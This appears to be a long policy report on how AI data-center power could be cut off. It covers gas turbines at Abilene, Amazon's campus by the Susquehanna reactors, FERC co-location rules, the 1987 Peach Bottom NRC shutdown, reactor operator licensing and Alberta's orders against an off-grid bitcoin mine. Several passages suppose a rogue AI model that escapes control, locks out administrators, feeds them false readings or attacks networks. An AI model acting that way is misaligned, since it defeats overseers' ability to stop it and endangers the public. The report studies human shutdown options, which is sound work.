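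Turbine makers also have remote monitoring centers. GE Vernova, which supplied five of Abilene's ten turbines, monitors customers' machines from a center in Atlanta. These centers mostly look for early signs of trouble and advise the plant's staff. The maker can stop a turbine only if the owner has given it that control, and neither Crusoe nor GE Vernova appears to have announced such an arrangement for Abilene.

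A data center can also equip its own switchgear for remote operation, as utilities do. Many owners are cautious about this because a mistaken command could black out a building or put power into equipment that someone is repairing. They may let remote staff see a breaker's position but require a person on site to open or close it.

### Whether only people on site can shut it down

In engineering terms, this claim is usually wrong. Oracle's administrators could turn off the servers without going to Abilene, and Crusoe's remote staff could stop the turbines and open breakers if the company has set up those controls. Shutting down the servers would stop the computing even if every generator kept running.

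People on site matter more if administrators can't rely on the network. Someone using the campus for a cyberattack might lock the administrators out, and an AI model that had escaped its operators' control might do the same or send them false readings. A person on site can open a breaker by hand without a password, and this is also harder to reverse remotely, especially if they lock the breaker open.

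For a government trying to shut down the campus, who employs the operators usually matters more than where they work. Officials could send a shutdown order to the headquarters of Crusoe, Oracle or OpenAI, which could assign the job to whichever staff could act fastest. If the company refused, its remote operators would have the same instructions as the night shift on site. The government could then ask a court to hold the company in contempt, or get legal authority to enter with police and qualified electricians. The electricians would need to do the switching, because a mistake with high-voltage equipment can kill.

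The outsiders best placed to help would be companies with their own controls, such as the utility, or a turbine maker that the owner has allowed to operate the turbines. But developers sometimes take over these outside controls too. Holbrook and colleagues report that Crusoe itself applied to build a 16-inch gas pipeline to the Duroc power plant in Abilene. If Crusoe owns that line, it also controls the valves closest to the plant, and the gas supplier can cut the flow only where the line joins its own network or further upstream.

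## Amazon's data centers beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant

In March 2024, the power company Talen Energy announced that it had sold Amazon a data center campus next to its Susquehanna nuclear plant in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania. The campus was to take its power directly from the plant. Federal regulators refused to let that direct supply grow, and in June 2025 the two companies agreed to send the power over the public grid instead.

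The new arrangement gives the local utility a breaker that can cut off the campus without disconnecting a reactor. But shutting down the reactors would no longer cut the campus's main supply.

### The sale and FERC's refusal

Susquehanna has two reactors of 1,260 MW each. Talen called the campus Cumulus, and Amazon planned to build up to 960 MW of data centers there, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator rejects amended Susquehanna power agreement*.

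A 2023 agreement allowed the plant to supply data centers with up to 150 MW from each reactor, or 300 MW in total. In June 2024 PJM, the regional grid operator, asked FERC, the federal energy regulator, to raise the total to 480 MW. According to FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024), PJM had found that the plant could divert 480 MW without materially affecting the grid, but that diverting more would require upgrades.

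FERC rejected the request on November 1, 2024, by two votes to one. A grid operator that wants to depart from the standard agreement under which power plants normally connect to the grid has to show that the different terms are necessary. The majority found that the applicants "failed to meet the high burden", according to ENR's *FERC Rejects Grid Connection Pact for Amazon Pa. Data Centers*. Then-chairman Willie Phillips dissented, calling the decision "a step backward for both electric reliability and national security."

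On April 10, 2025, the commission stood by its decision, as Nuclear News' *FERC denies Talen-Amazon agreement—again* (2025) reported. The plant's owner challenged the refusal in a federal appeals court, and FERC still listed the case in October 2025. Both rulings left in place the 300 MW the plant could already supply.

Much of the dispute was about money. Two utility companies, Exelon and AEP, argued that the campus would benefit from the grid without paying for it, which could cost other customers up to $140 million a year. That is about 3.4 cents for each kilowatt-hour the campus would use if it drew 480 MW almost constantly. The local utility, PPL, thought the estimate was too high. The power companies Constellation and Vistra said the campus would take nothing from the grid and so would shift no costs to other customers.

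PJM's independent market monitor called it an "illusion" that data centers at a nuclear plant could be fully isolated from the grid. The reactors would still depend on other power plants to keep the grid's frequency steady and to help restart the system after a blackout. This also matters to whether outsiders could shut the data centers down, because data centers that run on the reactors also rely on whatever the reactors need from the grid.

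### What the 2025 deal changed

Talen and Amazon announced a larger deal on June 11, 2025. It runs for 17 years, is worth $18 billion and covers up to 1,920 MW for Amazon's data centers across Pennsylvania, according to Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA*. That is about three quarters of the plant's capacity. The American Public Power Association, a trade group, reports that deliveries will reach the full amount by 2032 and continue through 2042.

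Talen Energy said at the time that the campus would move to grid supply after work on the transmission lines, which it expected to finish in spring 2026. Neither company appears to have announced that the work is complete. The contract is still in force, and Talen still counts Amazon's payments in its expected income through 2036 in *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement* (November 11, 2026).

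The campus originally connected on the plant's side of the point where the plant meets the grid. PPL could have opened its breakers there, but that would have disconnected a reactor along with the campus. PPL would have needed Talen or Amazon to switch off just the campus.

The 2023 agreement also required equipment that would separate the campus from the grid if the plant stopped generating. PPL doubted that this was enough, and told FERC that if a reactor tripped, a large load that its operators had never been able to monitor could suddenly appear on its lines. Exelon and AEP pointed to an unplanned reactor outage in November 2023, when apparently none of the load disconnected, which would mean that the grid was already acting as a backup supply.

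The version that FERC rejected would have given PJM more control. It banned equipment that would automatically move the campus to the second reactor when the first one stopped. Talen would have needed PJM's permission to switch, because PJM was counting on the second reactor to serve other customers. PJM could have refused and left the campus on its own backup until the first reactor restarted.

With grid supply, Amazon buys the electricity from Talen, but it arrives over the utility's lines, mixed with power from every other plant on the system. The table shows how various actions would affect the campus under each arrangement, assuming the protective equipment works and the campus has backup generators.

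| Action | Direct supply from the plant | Supply over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Talen opens the breaker between the plant and the campus | Campus switches to backup | Not applicable |
| PPL opens the breaker that feeds the campus | Not applicable | Campus switches to backup, and the reactors keep running |
| PPL disconnects one reactor | The reactor trips, and the load behind it switches to backup | The reactor trips, and the campus keeps running |
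| Both reactors shut down | Campus switches to backup | Campus keeps running on power from other plants |

Grid supply makes the campus easier to cut off. PPL can do it alone from a control room, without depriving the public of a large power plant. But someone with authority only over the plant has less control over the campus, because Amazon can run its computers without the reactors.

### FERC's rules for data centers beside power plants

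FERC's refusal applied only to one agreement and left the general question open. On December 18, 2025, in its *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing*, FERC found PJM's rules for co-located data centers unjust and unreasonable because they were unclear and inconsistent. It told PJM to require each of these data centers, or a supplier acting for it, to buy grid service.

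The customer can buy full network service, firm service up to a fixed number of megawatts, or non-firm service that PJM can interrupt. PJM must also offer an interruptible form of full service to customers waiting for grid upgrades.

A data center that buys less than full service could still draw more power than it has paid for, since the wires would carry it. FERC's follow-up order of June 18, 2026, *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing*, therefore requires equipment that holds the site to its limit. PJM had wanted to rely on penalties for customers with firm service, but FERC thought that too weak. Developers described a simple version of the equipment that monitors the flow of power, adjusts the site's consumption or generation, and disconnects the site from the grid if necessary.

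The switch that separates a co-located data center from the grid may belong to the data center or to the power plant, because FERC declined to decide who should own such equipment. FERC also left the equipment's location to the engineers. The customer may propose the design, but PJM and the companies that own the transmission lines must approve the equipment.

Wilson, Li and Grostefon (2026) report in *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* that PJM will end a customer's service agreement if the customer twice fails to follow an instruction to reduce its load. If the protective equipment malfunctions, PJM will suspend service for up to 120 days, and a second malfunction ends the agreement. PJM had argued that fines alone would not work because many of these customers could simply pay them.

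Developers replied that ending service was unnecessary because a transmission owner can manually disconnect a site that endangers the grid. PJM answered that the customer should be responsible for controlling its own load, and that a sudden, uncoordinated cut could have "disastrous and dangerous cascading system effects", in FERC's summary. In July 2026, northern Virginia lost load when one wave of disconnections set off another, which suggests that PJM's concern was justified.

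Old Dominion Electric Cooperative, which supplies local utilities in PJM's territory, asked FERC to consider protecting a utility from claims for damages if it has to disconnect a co-located data center that exceeds its limit or ignores an instruction. Without that protection, a utility might hesitate to open a breaker it controls, particularly if the customer could lose millions of dollars in revenue within hours.

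All of these rules concern power from the grid, so the plant next door can keep supplying a data center even if PJM ends the data center's service or equipment holds its imports to zero. PJM's proposal would also have let a disqualified customer buy full network service instead. Texas has a stronger rule for some sites that lets the grid operator call for the power plant's entire output.

The new services have not started. PJM proposed to begin them on June 1, 2029, and FERC asked it to justify the date and consider offering some services sooner. PJM's revised rules were due in August 2026. The rules should matter little to Amazon's campus once the rewiring is done, because FERC's definition of co-located load covers only customers connected on the power plant's side of the grid connection.

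### Why a reactor cannot simply leave the grid

Exelon and AEP told FERC that nuclear plants cannot run disconnected from the grid, even with a data center to supply. That is largely true of the reactors now operating in the United States, so a developer probably could not avoid these issues by taking a reactor and its data center off the grid together.

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. Each Susquehanna reactor can produce about 3,950 MW of heat at full power. By a standard approximation, it would still give off about 6% of that (roughly 240 MW) in the first seconds after shutdown, 1% (40 MW) after an hour and 0.5% (20 MW) after a day. The plant needs electricity to run the pumps and valves that remove this heat, but once shut down it no longer generates its own.

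The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors and can order them to shut down, generally requires plants to have two independent circuits bringing grid power to their safety systems. Plants also have emergency generators, usually diesel, but the NRC does not treat those as a replacement for the grid. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, three reactors melted down after an earthquake cut the plant's grid power and a tsunami then disabled most of its generators.

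The operating license limits how long a reactor can run without these circuits. The NRC publishes standard conditions for each main reactor type, and those for Susquehanna's type, a General Electric boiling water reactor, include these limits:

| Grid circuits available | Time allowed for repair | If the repair takes longer | Latest shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two | 72 hours | Shut down within another 12 hours | 84 hours |
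| None | 24 hours to restore one | Shut down within another 12 hours | 36 hours |

When one circuit fails, operators must also check the other within an hour and every eight hours after that. Operators of pressurized water reactors, the more common type in the United States, have the same time for repairs but only six hours to stop the nuclear reaction once that time runs out. Each plant's license sets the binding limits, and the NRC has allowed some plants more time for repairs.

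These limits apply even if the reactor is running normally, such as when the grid's voltage is too low to power the safety equipment reliably. Most US reactors would shut down long before any of the deadlines if they lost their main connection to the grid. A reactor at Susquehanna with only 150 MW of data centers connected to it would then have nowhere to send almost 90% of its output. The turbine's valves would close to keep it from spinning too fast, and the reactor would shut down automatically within seconds.

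Some reactors elsewhere are designed so that they can run for a few hours without the grid. In the blackout of August 2003, nine US reactors shut down, while four Canadian reactors disconnected from the grid and kept running at reduced power, ready to help restore it. Running without the grid for years is much harder, and an American owner would also need the NRC to change the reactor's license.

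A reactor would also be a poor match for an AI data center on an isolated system. US reactors usually run at constant output, and Exelon and AEP's expert told FERC that other plants would have to adjust to changes in the data center's demand. The expert added that Susquehanna could not restart the system after a blackout. Batteries and gas engines could follow demand and restart the system, but adding them would mean building a second power plant.

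PPL could therefore force a reactor to stop by disconnecting it from the grid, without entering the plant. This would be a bad way to turn off the data centers, because the campus is now due to run on grid power and the computers would stay on. The public would also lose 1,260 MW of supply, and if the reactor's safety circuits lost power too, it would depend on its emergency generators.

### Nuclear fuel compared with gas

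A fuel supplier can't quickly shut down a nuclear plant by withholding deliveries, because operators load enough fuel for 18 to 24 months. At Susquehanna, each reactor runs for about two years between refuelings. A gas plant without stored fuel, by contrast, stops within minutes if the pipeline company closes its valve.

A 1,260 MW gas plant would need about 175 billion cubic feet of gas to store the same amount of energy, assuming the fuel consumption estimated for Frontier, the off-grid campus in Shackelford County. That is almost three quarters of the storage capacity that Energy Transfer, Frontier's gas supplier, plans to have for all its customers.

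A government could block the next delivery of nuclear fuel, but a reactor might keep running for almost two years afterward. It could run even longer if the replacement fuel had already arrived, or if the operators lowered its power to stretch the fuel they had. Susquehanna's two reactors refuel in different years, so one would probably still have plenty of fuel when the other ran low.

The licensed operators on duty can easily stop a reactor from its control room, without help from a utility or a fuel supplier. In an emergency, the control rods enter the core within a few seconds and end the chain reaction. Someone outside the plant needs either the operators' cooperation or the legal authority to order the shutdown. Even after a shutdown, the data center stays on if the grid or its own generators can supply it.

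### Plans for off-grid reactors

The latest large nuclear deals keep the grid connection. In October 2026, Google signed a 20-year agreement with Constellation for 890 MW of additional nuclear capacity in PJM's territory (Walton, 2026, *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*). Amazon also signed an agreement with Constellation, which will add 190 MW at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland and extend the plant's life (World Nuclear News, 2026, *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal*). Talen and Amazon are also considering small new reactors in Pennsylvania, intended to add power to PJM's grid.

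The closest thing to a large off-grid plan is in Texas. Fermi America, co-founded by former energy secretary Rick Perry, applied to the NRC in 2025 for permission to build and operate four large Westinghouse AP1000 reactors at a data center campus near Amarillo. It planned to start with gas and have the first reactor running in 2032. It also arranged to buy up to 200 MW from the local utility, so the site would run mostly on its own power but wouldn't be strictly off-grid.

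The 2032 date looks optimistic. The first AP1000 built in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took ten years from the first concrete for the reactor to commercial operation.

Aalo Atomics has a much smaller project, a 10 MW test reactor at Idaho National Laboratory. It broke ground in August 2025 and planned to put a data center beside the reactor. That would be a useful trial of running computers from a dedicated reactor, but a single test reactor is far from a commercial power supply for a large AI campus.

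Newer reactor designs weaken the safety argument for staying on the grid. The AP1000's emergency cooling relies on gravity and natural circulation, and can work for 72 hours without the grid or diesel generators. The NRC has exempted the design from the requirement for a second grid circuit. It has also approved a small NuScale reactor whose safety systems need no outside electricity. The owners of an off-grid reactor would still need another source of power to start it and to run the data center during refueling.

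If developers solve those problems, outsiders could not cut the reactor's part of the supply by opening a utility breaker or closing a gas valve. Some small designs would run for five years or more on one load of fuel. At a site like the one Fermi America planned, a pipeline company could stop the gas plant, but the reactors would keep running until their operators shut them down.

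## Peach Bottom, 1987: how the US nuclear regulator shuts a reactor down

On March 31, 1987, the NRC, which licenses US reactors, ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down its Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania because control room operators were sleeping on duty. Only one reactor was running, and the company began shutting it down ten minutes after it received the order. Neither reactor restarted for more than two years.

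The danger at Peach Bottom came from how the company ran the plant. The NRC would find it much harder to justify a shutdown order based on what a customer does with the electricity.

### From a tip to a cold reactor

On March 24, a confidential source told the NRC that Peach Bottom's operators were sleeping in the control room. The agency kept inspectors there around the clock while it checked the report, according to a chronology filed with Gallo's *Enforcement History* (1987), a memo by an NRC branch chief. By March 29, investigators had confirmed through interviews that the report was true.

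All three reactor operators at Peach Bottom had once been asleep while their supervisor read a magazine. Operators had also gathered around a computer to play a game. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), crew members had been sleeping or otherwise inattentive for at least five months, particularly on the shift from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. In *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, Stello (1988) told the NRC's commissioners that the crew had at times left the control room area unattended.

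The company also heard about the allegation, and on March 27 a vice president told managers to suspend anyone who appeared to be asleep at his post. That did not satisfy the NRC, which had concluded that plant managers either already knew about the sleeping or should have known.

An NRC official delivered the order in person at 11:30 a.m. on March 31. The operators started reducing Unit 3 from full power at 11:40. The order allowed 36 hours to reach cold shutdown, with the reactor's water below boiling point, and Unit 3 was there by midnight. It would have stopped supplying electricity well before then, since a reactor leaves the grid long before its water cools.

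The NRC's order stopped one reactor at Peach Bottom and kept the other, Unit 2, from starting. The NRC's notice shows that Unit 2 was already off for refueling. Lochbaum (2018), however, writes in *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that the NRC shut down two operating reactors.

### What restart took

The company had to give the NRC a detailed plan for running the plant safely before it could propose a restart. It submitted one in August 1987. The NRC put its review on hold in October because the plan did not explain how the company would find and fix its own problems in the future, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). In the revised plan, the company admitted that senior executives had failed to recognize how serious the problems were.

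The table combines that report with dates from the NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1990) and with *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1989), which records the commissioners' vote.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 8, 1988 | Company submits its revised plan |
| October 1988 | NRC accepts the plan |
| April 17, 1989 | Commissioners vote 3–0 to let their staff permit a restart |
| April 26, 1989 | NRC allows Unit 2 to run at up to 35% power |
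| June 28, 1989 | Limit rises to 70% |
| July 21, 1989 | NRC allows Unit 2 to run at full power |
| October 5, 1989 | NRC ends the order |
| November 20, 1989 | Unit 3 restarts its chain reaction |
| January 5, 1990 | Unit 3 reaches full power |

The NRC's letter of April 26, *Modification of Requirements of Order* (1989), explains why the agency allowed the restart in stages. The NRC found the company ready to start up safely but required it to prove, with a reactor running, that its changes worked. The order accounts for only part of Unit 3's time offline, because the company also replaced much of the reactor's piping, a job it finished in August 1988.

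The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including plant modifications, replacement power and its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* (1989). The company retrained its operators and replaced the control room's high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones.

The shutdown cost the company far more than the fine. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) calculated that replacement power for April 1987 alone cost about $5.9 million, so the fine equaled roughly six days of replacement power. The company told the commission that it would not try to charge customers for replacement costs caused solely by the order.

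The NRC also fined 33 current or former operators $500 to $1,000 each, the first time it had penalized individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*.

When the NRC ordered the shutdown, it had no published guidelines on how bad a plant's problems had to be before it would shut the plant down. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office, criticized this in 1987 and reported that the commissioners could not agree on the matter. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) asked for written restart criteria, which the NRC adopted in March 1990.

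The NRC still has wide discretion. In 2007 a guard at Peach Bottom videotaped other security guards sleeping. The agency neither shut the reactors down nor fined anyone, and Lochbaum complains about this. It might reasonably have considered a sleeping reactor operator a more immediate danger than a sleeping guard, but Lochbaum is right that managers had tolerated both.

### How the law works

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets the NRC issue orders to protect health, to minimize danger to life or property, and to promote "the common defense and security". The NRC can also revoke or suspend a plant's license if the owner breaks its terms, or if new facts emerge that would have justified refusing the license.

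Under the regulation 10 CFR 2.202, the NRC serves the company with an order that describes the violations, hazardous conditions or other facts behind it. The order must also explain how to answer it and request a hearing. Companies can normally contest an order or correct the problem before it takes effect.

The NRC can make an order effective immediately if it finds, and gives its reasons for finding, that public health, safety or interest requires this or that the violation was willful. At Peach Bottom, Victor Stello, the NRC's top staff official, signed the order without a vote of the commissioners. He wrote that he lacked "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, and that continued operation was therefore an immediate threat to the public.

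The NRC can order a shutdown even if the company is not at fault. In March 1979 it ordered five reactors to shut down because engineers had used a faulty method to calculate whether the reactors' pipes would survive an earthquake. Immediate orders do not always stop a reactor. The *Order Modifying License Effective Immediately* that the NRC issued to Peach Bottom in 1984 required the company to review its procedures.

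Rules the NRC added in 1992 let a company ask the hearing officer to set aside an order's immediate effect. The company has to show that the order rests on mere suspicion, unfounded allegations or error. The reactor stays off while the officer decides.

Other people affected by an order can ask for a hearing, but the NRC can limit it to whether the order should stand. A federal appeals court approved that limit in 1983, when Massachusetts wanted stricter measures at another plant. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1987) nonetheless petitioned for a full public hearing before any restart at Peach Bottom, also citing a rule that lets anyone ask the NRC to take action against a plant. The NRC held public meetings and took comments from Pennsylvania and neighboring Maryland before it approved the restart.

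In the terms used for data centers, this is a shutdown order rather than a direct cut, because the NRC cannot turn a reactor off itself. At Peach Bottom, the people who turned the reactor off belonged to the workforce the NRC had just declared unfit to run it.

If a company refused, the NRC could seek a court injunction and large daily fines, and the Justice Department could prosecute willful violations. In cases of extreme importance to national security or public safety, the Atomic Energy Act also lets the NRC "enter upon and operate the facility" before any hearing. The NRC has never kept spare crews to do this. Operators' licenses are valid only for the plants they name, so a government taking over a reactor would need help from people who already worked there, at least at first.

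### Whether a customer's AI could justify an order

The NRC would probably lack grounds to shut down a safely running reactor even if the data center next door were running an AI model that had escaped its operators' control. The agency's usual test is whether the company running the plant can do so without endangering the public.

Courts have read the NRC's safety powers as concerning radiation. In 1969 a federal appeals court held that the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, could not refuse a license on the grounds that a reactor's hot water would damage a river. Congress soon required federal agencies to consider environmental harm, but it did not tell nuclear regulators to judge how customers use electricity. The behavior of a data center's computers is much less directly connected to the reactor than the hot water was.

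The Atomic Energy Commission read "common defense and security" narrowly, to cover matters such as keeping nuclear material safe, protecting secrets and preventing foreign control of reactors. Another appeals court accepted that reading in 1968. An AI model attacking hospitals or military networks would threaten national security in the ordinary sense, so a lawyer could argue that the NRC may stop a reactor that keeps the model running. Courts today owe less deference to an agency's reading of a law, so a judge might reconsider the phrase, though a sudden expansion would be hard to defend.

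After the September 11, 2001, attacks, the NRC imposed new security measures on every operating nuclear plant, with immediate effect. The threat came from outside the plants, as it would with a rogue AI model, but the agency feared an attack on the reactors themselves.

The section of the Act best suited to this purpose was written for wartime. If Congress declares war or a national emergency, the NRC may suspend any license when it judges this necessary to the common defense and security. The section does not require the reactor to be unsafe. But a presidential declaration is not enough, so Congress would have to act while the model was running.

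The NRC would have much stronger grounds if the model threatened the plant. It could act, for example, if the model broke into the reactor's control systems, or if swings in the data center's demand kept disturbing the reactor and the owner failed to fix the problem. Even if the NRC shut the reactor down, a data center that also had grid power would stay on.

### Who has to be in the control room

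Federal rules set a minimum crew for nuclear plants, but not for gas plants. Only people with a personal NRC license, or trainees under their supervision, may work a reactor's controls. Under Part 55 of the NRC's regulations, each candidate must pass a medical examination, a written test and an operating test. The license lasts six years, and the holder must keep passing tests and working regular shifts to use it. Senior operators have a higher license that allows them to direct other operators.

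Another regulation, 10 CFR 50.54, sets the smallest licensed crew for each shift. The numbers depend on how many reactors are running and how many control rooms the plant has. Peach Bottom's two reactors share one control room:

| Reactors running | Senior operators | Operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| One | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Two | 2 | 3 | 5 |

With both reactors running, three of the five must be in the control room at all times: one senior operator and one licensed person at each reactor's controls. The other two can be elsewhere on site. A plant with two separate control rooms needs seven licensed people when both reactors are running.

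A plant like Peach Bottom needs at least 25 licensed operators, assuming about five people per round-the-clock post, as at Abilene. It had 36 at the time of the order, according to Lochbaum. Neither number includes guards, mechanics, radiation specialists or the unlicensed staff who work valves and pumps around the plant.

The minimum crew requirement did not prevent the trouble in 1987. Investigators found that on one shift the superintendent was asleep, the supervisor and two operators were asleep in the control room, and the third operator was in another room. These five people were apparently the entire required crew.

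The NRC had already told operators in a 1981 circular to stay alert and be able to act before conditions became unsafe. Plant procedures, based on an industry standard, also authorize the operator at the controls to shut a reactor down without first asking a manager if its safety is in doubt. These procedures are written for faults in the plant, so an operator who stopped a healthy reactor because of a news report about an AI model would be acting outside them and might be fired.

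### The inspectors who work at the plant

The NRC also stations its own employees, called resident inspectors, at every operating nuclear power plant. A plant with two reactors usually has two. The owner must give them office space and the same immediate access as regular plant employees. They can watch the control room, read logs, question staff and arrive unannounced at night.

NRC inspectors are not allowed to operate the reactor or direct the people who do. If they see something dangerous, they can tell the plant's managers and call the NRC's regional office, but any order has to come from a more senior official, and the operators have to carry it out.

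Peach Bottom had three resident inspectors, one more than most plants of its size, but the NRC learned from a tip that operators were sleeping on duty. In June 1985, an inspector had seen one operator with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator said he had only been pretending, to make the inspector think he was asleep.

That account comes from congressional testimony filed with the memo *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* (Gutierrez, 1987). The memo records a claim that an operator twice had to wake an NRC inspector. The claim reached the agency fourth-hand, through the company's own lawyer, and deserves little weight without confirmation.

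If someone outside the company ordered a shutdown, resident inspectors could tell the government whether the company had obeyed. No federal employee has a similar post at the gas plants in Abilene or Southaven. But resident inspectors watch the reactor, and have no general right to enter a customer's data center and check whether its servers are off.

### New rules for new reactors

The fixed crew table suits large reactors because they spread the crew's cost over more electricity. At about $200,000 a year per person, including benefits, Peach Bottom's 25 required operators would cost $5 million a year. Its two reactors, listed at 1,098 MW each in 1988, would generate about 17 million megawatt-hours a year, so the crew would add roughly 30 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour.

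Under the same table, a single 10 MW reactor would need four licensed people per shift, or 20 in all. They would cost $4 million a year and add about $50 to each megawatt-hour, often as much as the wholesale price of electricity. A 1 GW campus would need a hundred such reactors and could hardly put four people at each.

The NRC has already made exceptions for designs that need little help from operators. In 2021 it accepted a plan for three licensed operators to run up to 12 of NuScale's small reactors from one control room.

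**Part 53**, a set of licensing rules the NRC completed in 2026, makes this approach more general. Companies can use it instead of the older rules, which still apply to existing plants. Under the version the NRC proposed in October 2024, an applicant would design its own staffing plan and show through analysis and testing that the crew can do its job.

The proposal would also create a new kind of operator for reactors that can stay safe in an accident without human action. The company would train and test these operators under a program the NRC had approved, and a general license would cover everyone who passed, so the NRC would no longer examine and license each person. Somebody would still have to monitor the reactor continuously and be able to shut it down.

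Supporters argue that an operator who has nothing to do in an accident should not need the same license as one who has to prevent a meltdown. Critics reply that nobody has years of operating experience with most of these designs, so the claim that the reactors need no human help rests on calculations. Critics can also point to Peach Bottom, where the company failed to supervise its operators even though the NRC had tested each of them.

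The older rules require licensed operators on site and at the controls, so a company that wanted to run a reactor remotely would need an exemption or new rules. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations and create a faster process for licensing microreactors, with final rules due by late November 2026. The NRC has been working on a separate set of rules, Part 57, for these very small reactors. No commercial power reactor in the United States appears to be operated remotely yet.

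Developers want to monitor many reactors from one control center, partly to save on wages. They point out that a microreactor holds far less radioactive material than a large plant and may cool itself without pumps. The main objection is that a remote control link gives attackers another way in, and losing the link could leave nobody able to see what the reactor is doing. Designers can make the reactor shut itself down when the link fails, but that makes the power supply less dependable.

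A remote center could make it easier for a government to stop the reactor, since one order there might reach dozens of sites. But officials who went to the reactor might find only guards or maintenance workers, with no authority to work the controls.

Reactors outside NRC licensing depart furthest from the Peach Bottom system. The Energy Department can authorize reactors that companies run on its behalf, and the Defense Department can authorize military ones. Neither kind needs an NRC license, although the NRC may advise. A reactor that sells electricity commercially generally needs one. It is unsettled how far the Energy Department's exemption would apply to a reactor that mainly served a private company's data center.

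In August 2025 the Energy Department chose 11 projects for a pilot program, including one by Aalo Atomics, the company planning a data center beside its test reactor in Idaho. The goal was for at least three reactors to achieve a chain reaction by July 4, 2026. A reactor can do that while producing almost no power, so even a project that met the deadline could be years from supplying a data center.

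The Army has a program called Janus to put privately owned microreactors on its bases, and named nine candidate bases in November 2025. Trump has ordered the Army to have a reactor operating at a domestic base by September 30, 2028.

Supporters say the two departments have run reactors for decades and can approve a test far sooner than the NRC could approve a commercial plant. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, object that the Energy Department is promoting reactors whose safety it has to judge. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it had the same conflict. The president has told the NRC to speed up its review of designs that either department has tested, so a decision made outside the NRC could later affect commercial reactors.

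### How much the license still guarantees

At every large reactor now running in the United States, someone with a personal federal license is at the controls at all hours and can stop the reactor within seconds. The government can fine that person or revoke the license, even if the employer objects. It has no such power over the people who run xAI's turbines. The recent Google and Amazon deals with Constellation rely on existing plants, where these rules still apply.

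The requirement is weakening mainly for small reactors, which supply almost none of the electricity that AI data centers use today. Under Part 53, the operator may be someone only the company has tested, and could be hundreds of miles away if the reactor is run remotely. At an Energy Department reactor, the contractor normally certifies its own operators under the department's rules.

Even with less licensing, the government could still control some reactors through the Energy Department, which can put shutdown terms in its contracts and leases. These terms could cover a dangerous AI model as well as a dangerous reactor. But a May 2025 executive order told the department to designate AI data centers at its sites as critical defense facilities where appropriate, so the officials with the most power to stop those reactors may have strong reasons to keep them running.

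## Alberta's orders against a bitcoin mine with its own gas generators

In August 2021, the Alberta Utilities Commission, which regulates power plants in the Canadian province, ordered Link Global Technologies, a small Vancouver company, to shut down two gas-fired plants that it used to power bitcoin-mining computers. Neither plant had a grid connection, so no utility could cut the power, and the commission relied entirely on an order to the owner.

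Alberta's orders are a close precedent for shutting down an off-grid AI data center. Link Global's computers mined bitcoin instead of running AI, but they got their power much as Frontier's will, from gas engines on the same property. The main difference is size, as Frontier's permit allows about 300 times the 8.5 MW combined capacity of Link Global's two plants.

### How the commission found out

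Link Global's first plant (3.5 MW) started on June 26, 2020, near Kirkwall, in a thinly populated part of the province. Its second (5 MW) started on August 27 in Sturgeon County, near Edmonton. The company did not apply for approval or consult the neighbors, according to the Alberta Utilities Commission's *Allegations against Link Global Technologies Inc* (2022), which reissues the August 2021 decision with an addendum. The company later said it had not known the rules.

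The Sturgeon plant was about 685 meters from the nearest houses in the community of Greystone Manor. Residents complained about the noise, and the commission's enforcement staff investigated. Link Global's own consultant found that the plant exceeded the nighttime limit by up to 1.7 decibels.

On March 12, 2021, enforcement staff asked the commission to stop the Sturgeon plant immediately while it considered the case. A week later, the commission instead ordered Link Global to shut the plant down every night from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and confirm by letter that it had done so.

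### Six days to turn off four generators

Link Global did not have all four generators off at night until March 25. The generators burned gas from another company, MAGA Energy, which had wells on the same site. The wells produced slightly more gas than the generators needed, and the surplus went into a pipeline. MAGA warned that the generators would have to stop one at a time to protect its gas plant. Over the next few days, the companies found that the gas plant could not keep running without the generators, so MAGA began shutting it down every night too.

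Meanwhile, the commission couldn't tell whether Link Global was obeying. The company emailed on March 20 that it would shut off the units that night, but a neighbor reported that they were still running after dark. On March 23 the commission gave Link Global 12 hours to confirm the shutdown in writing and said it would send inspectors. The inspectors visited on March 25 and returned that evening to watch the generators stop. The company's written confirmation did not arrive until April 8.

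The commission accepted the gradual shutdown because its order had said "immediately and in a safe manner". It found Link Global in breach only for failing to report what it was doing. A gas engine can stop within minutes, so in a real emergency the companies could presumably have tolerated some disruption at the gas plant and finished much sooner. The reporting problem would be worse in an emergency, because officials would need to know within minutes whether the computers were off. Nuclear plants have resident inspectors who could check a shutdown in person.

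### Why Link Global needed approval

Alberta's Hydro and Electric Energy Act prohibits building or operating a power plant without the commission's approval. It exempts people who generate electricity solely for their own use, but the commission can limit the exemption. In 2021, the owner of a small plant had to meet five conditions. The table shows whether Link Global's plants had met them by the time of the August decision.

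| Condition | Sturgeon | Kirkwall |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity under 10 MW | Met | Met |
| Power solely for the owner's use | Met since March 8, 2021 | Met since March 8, 2021 |
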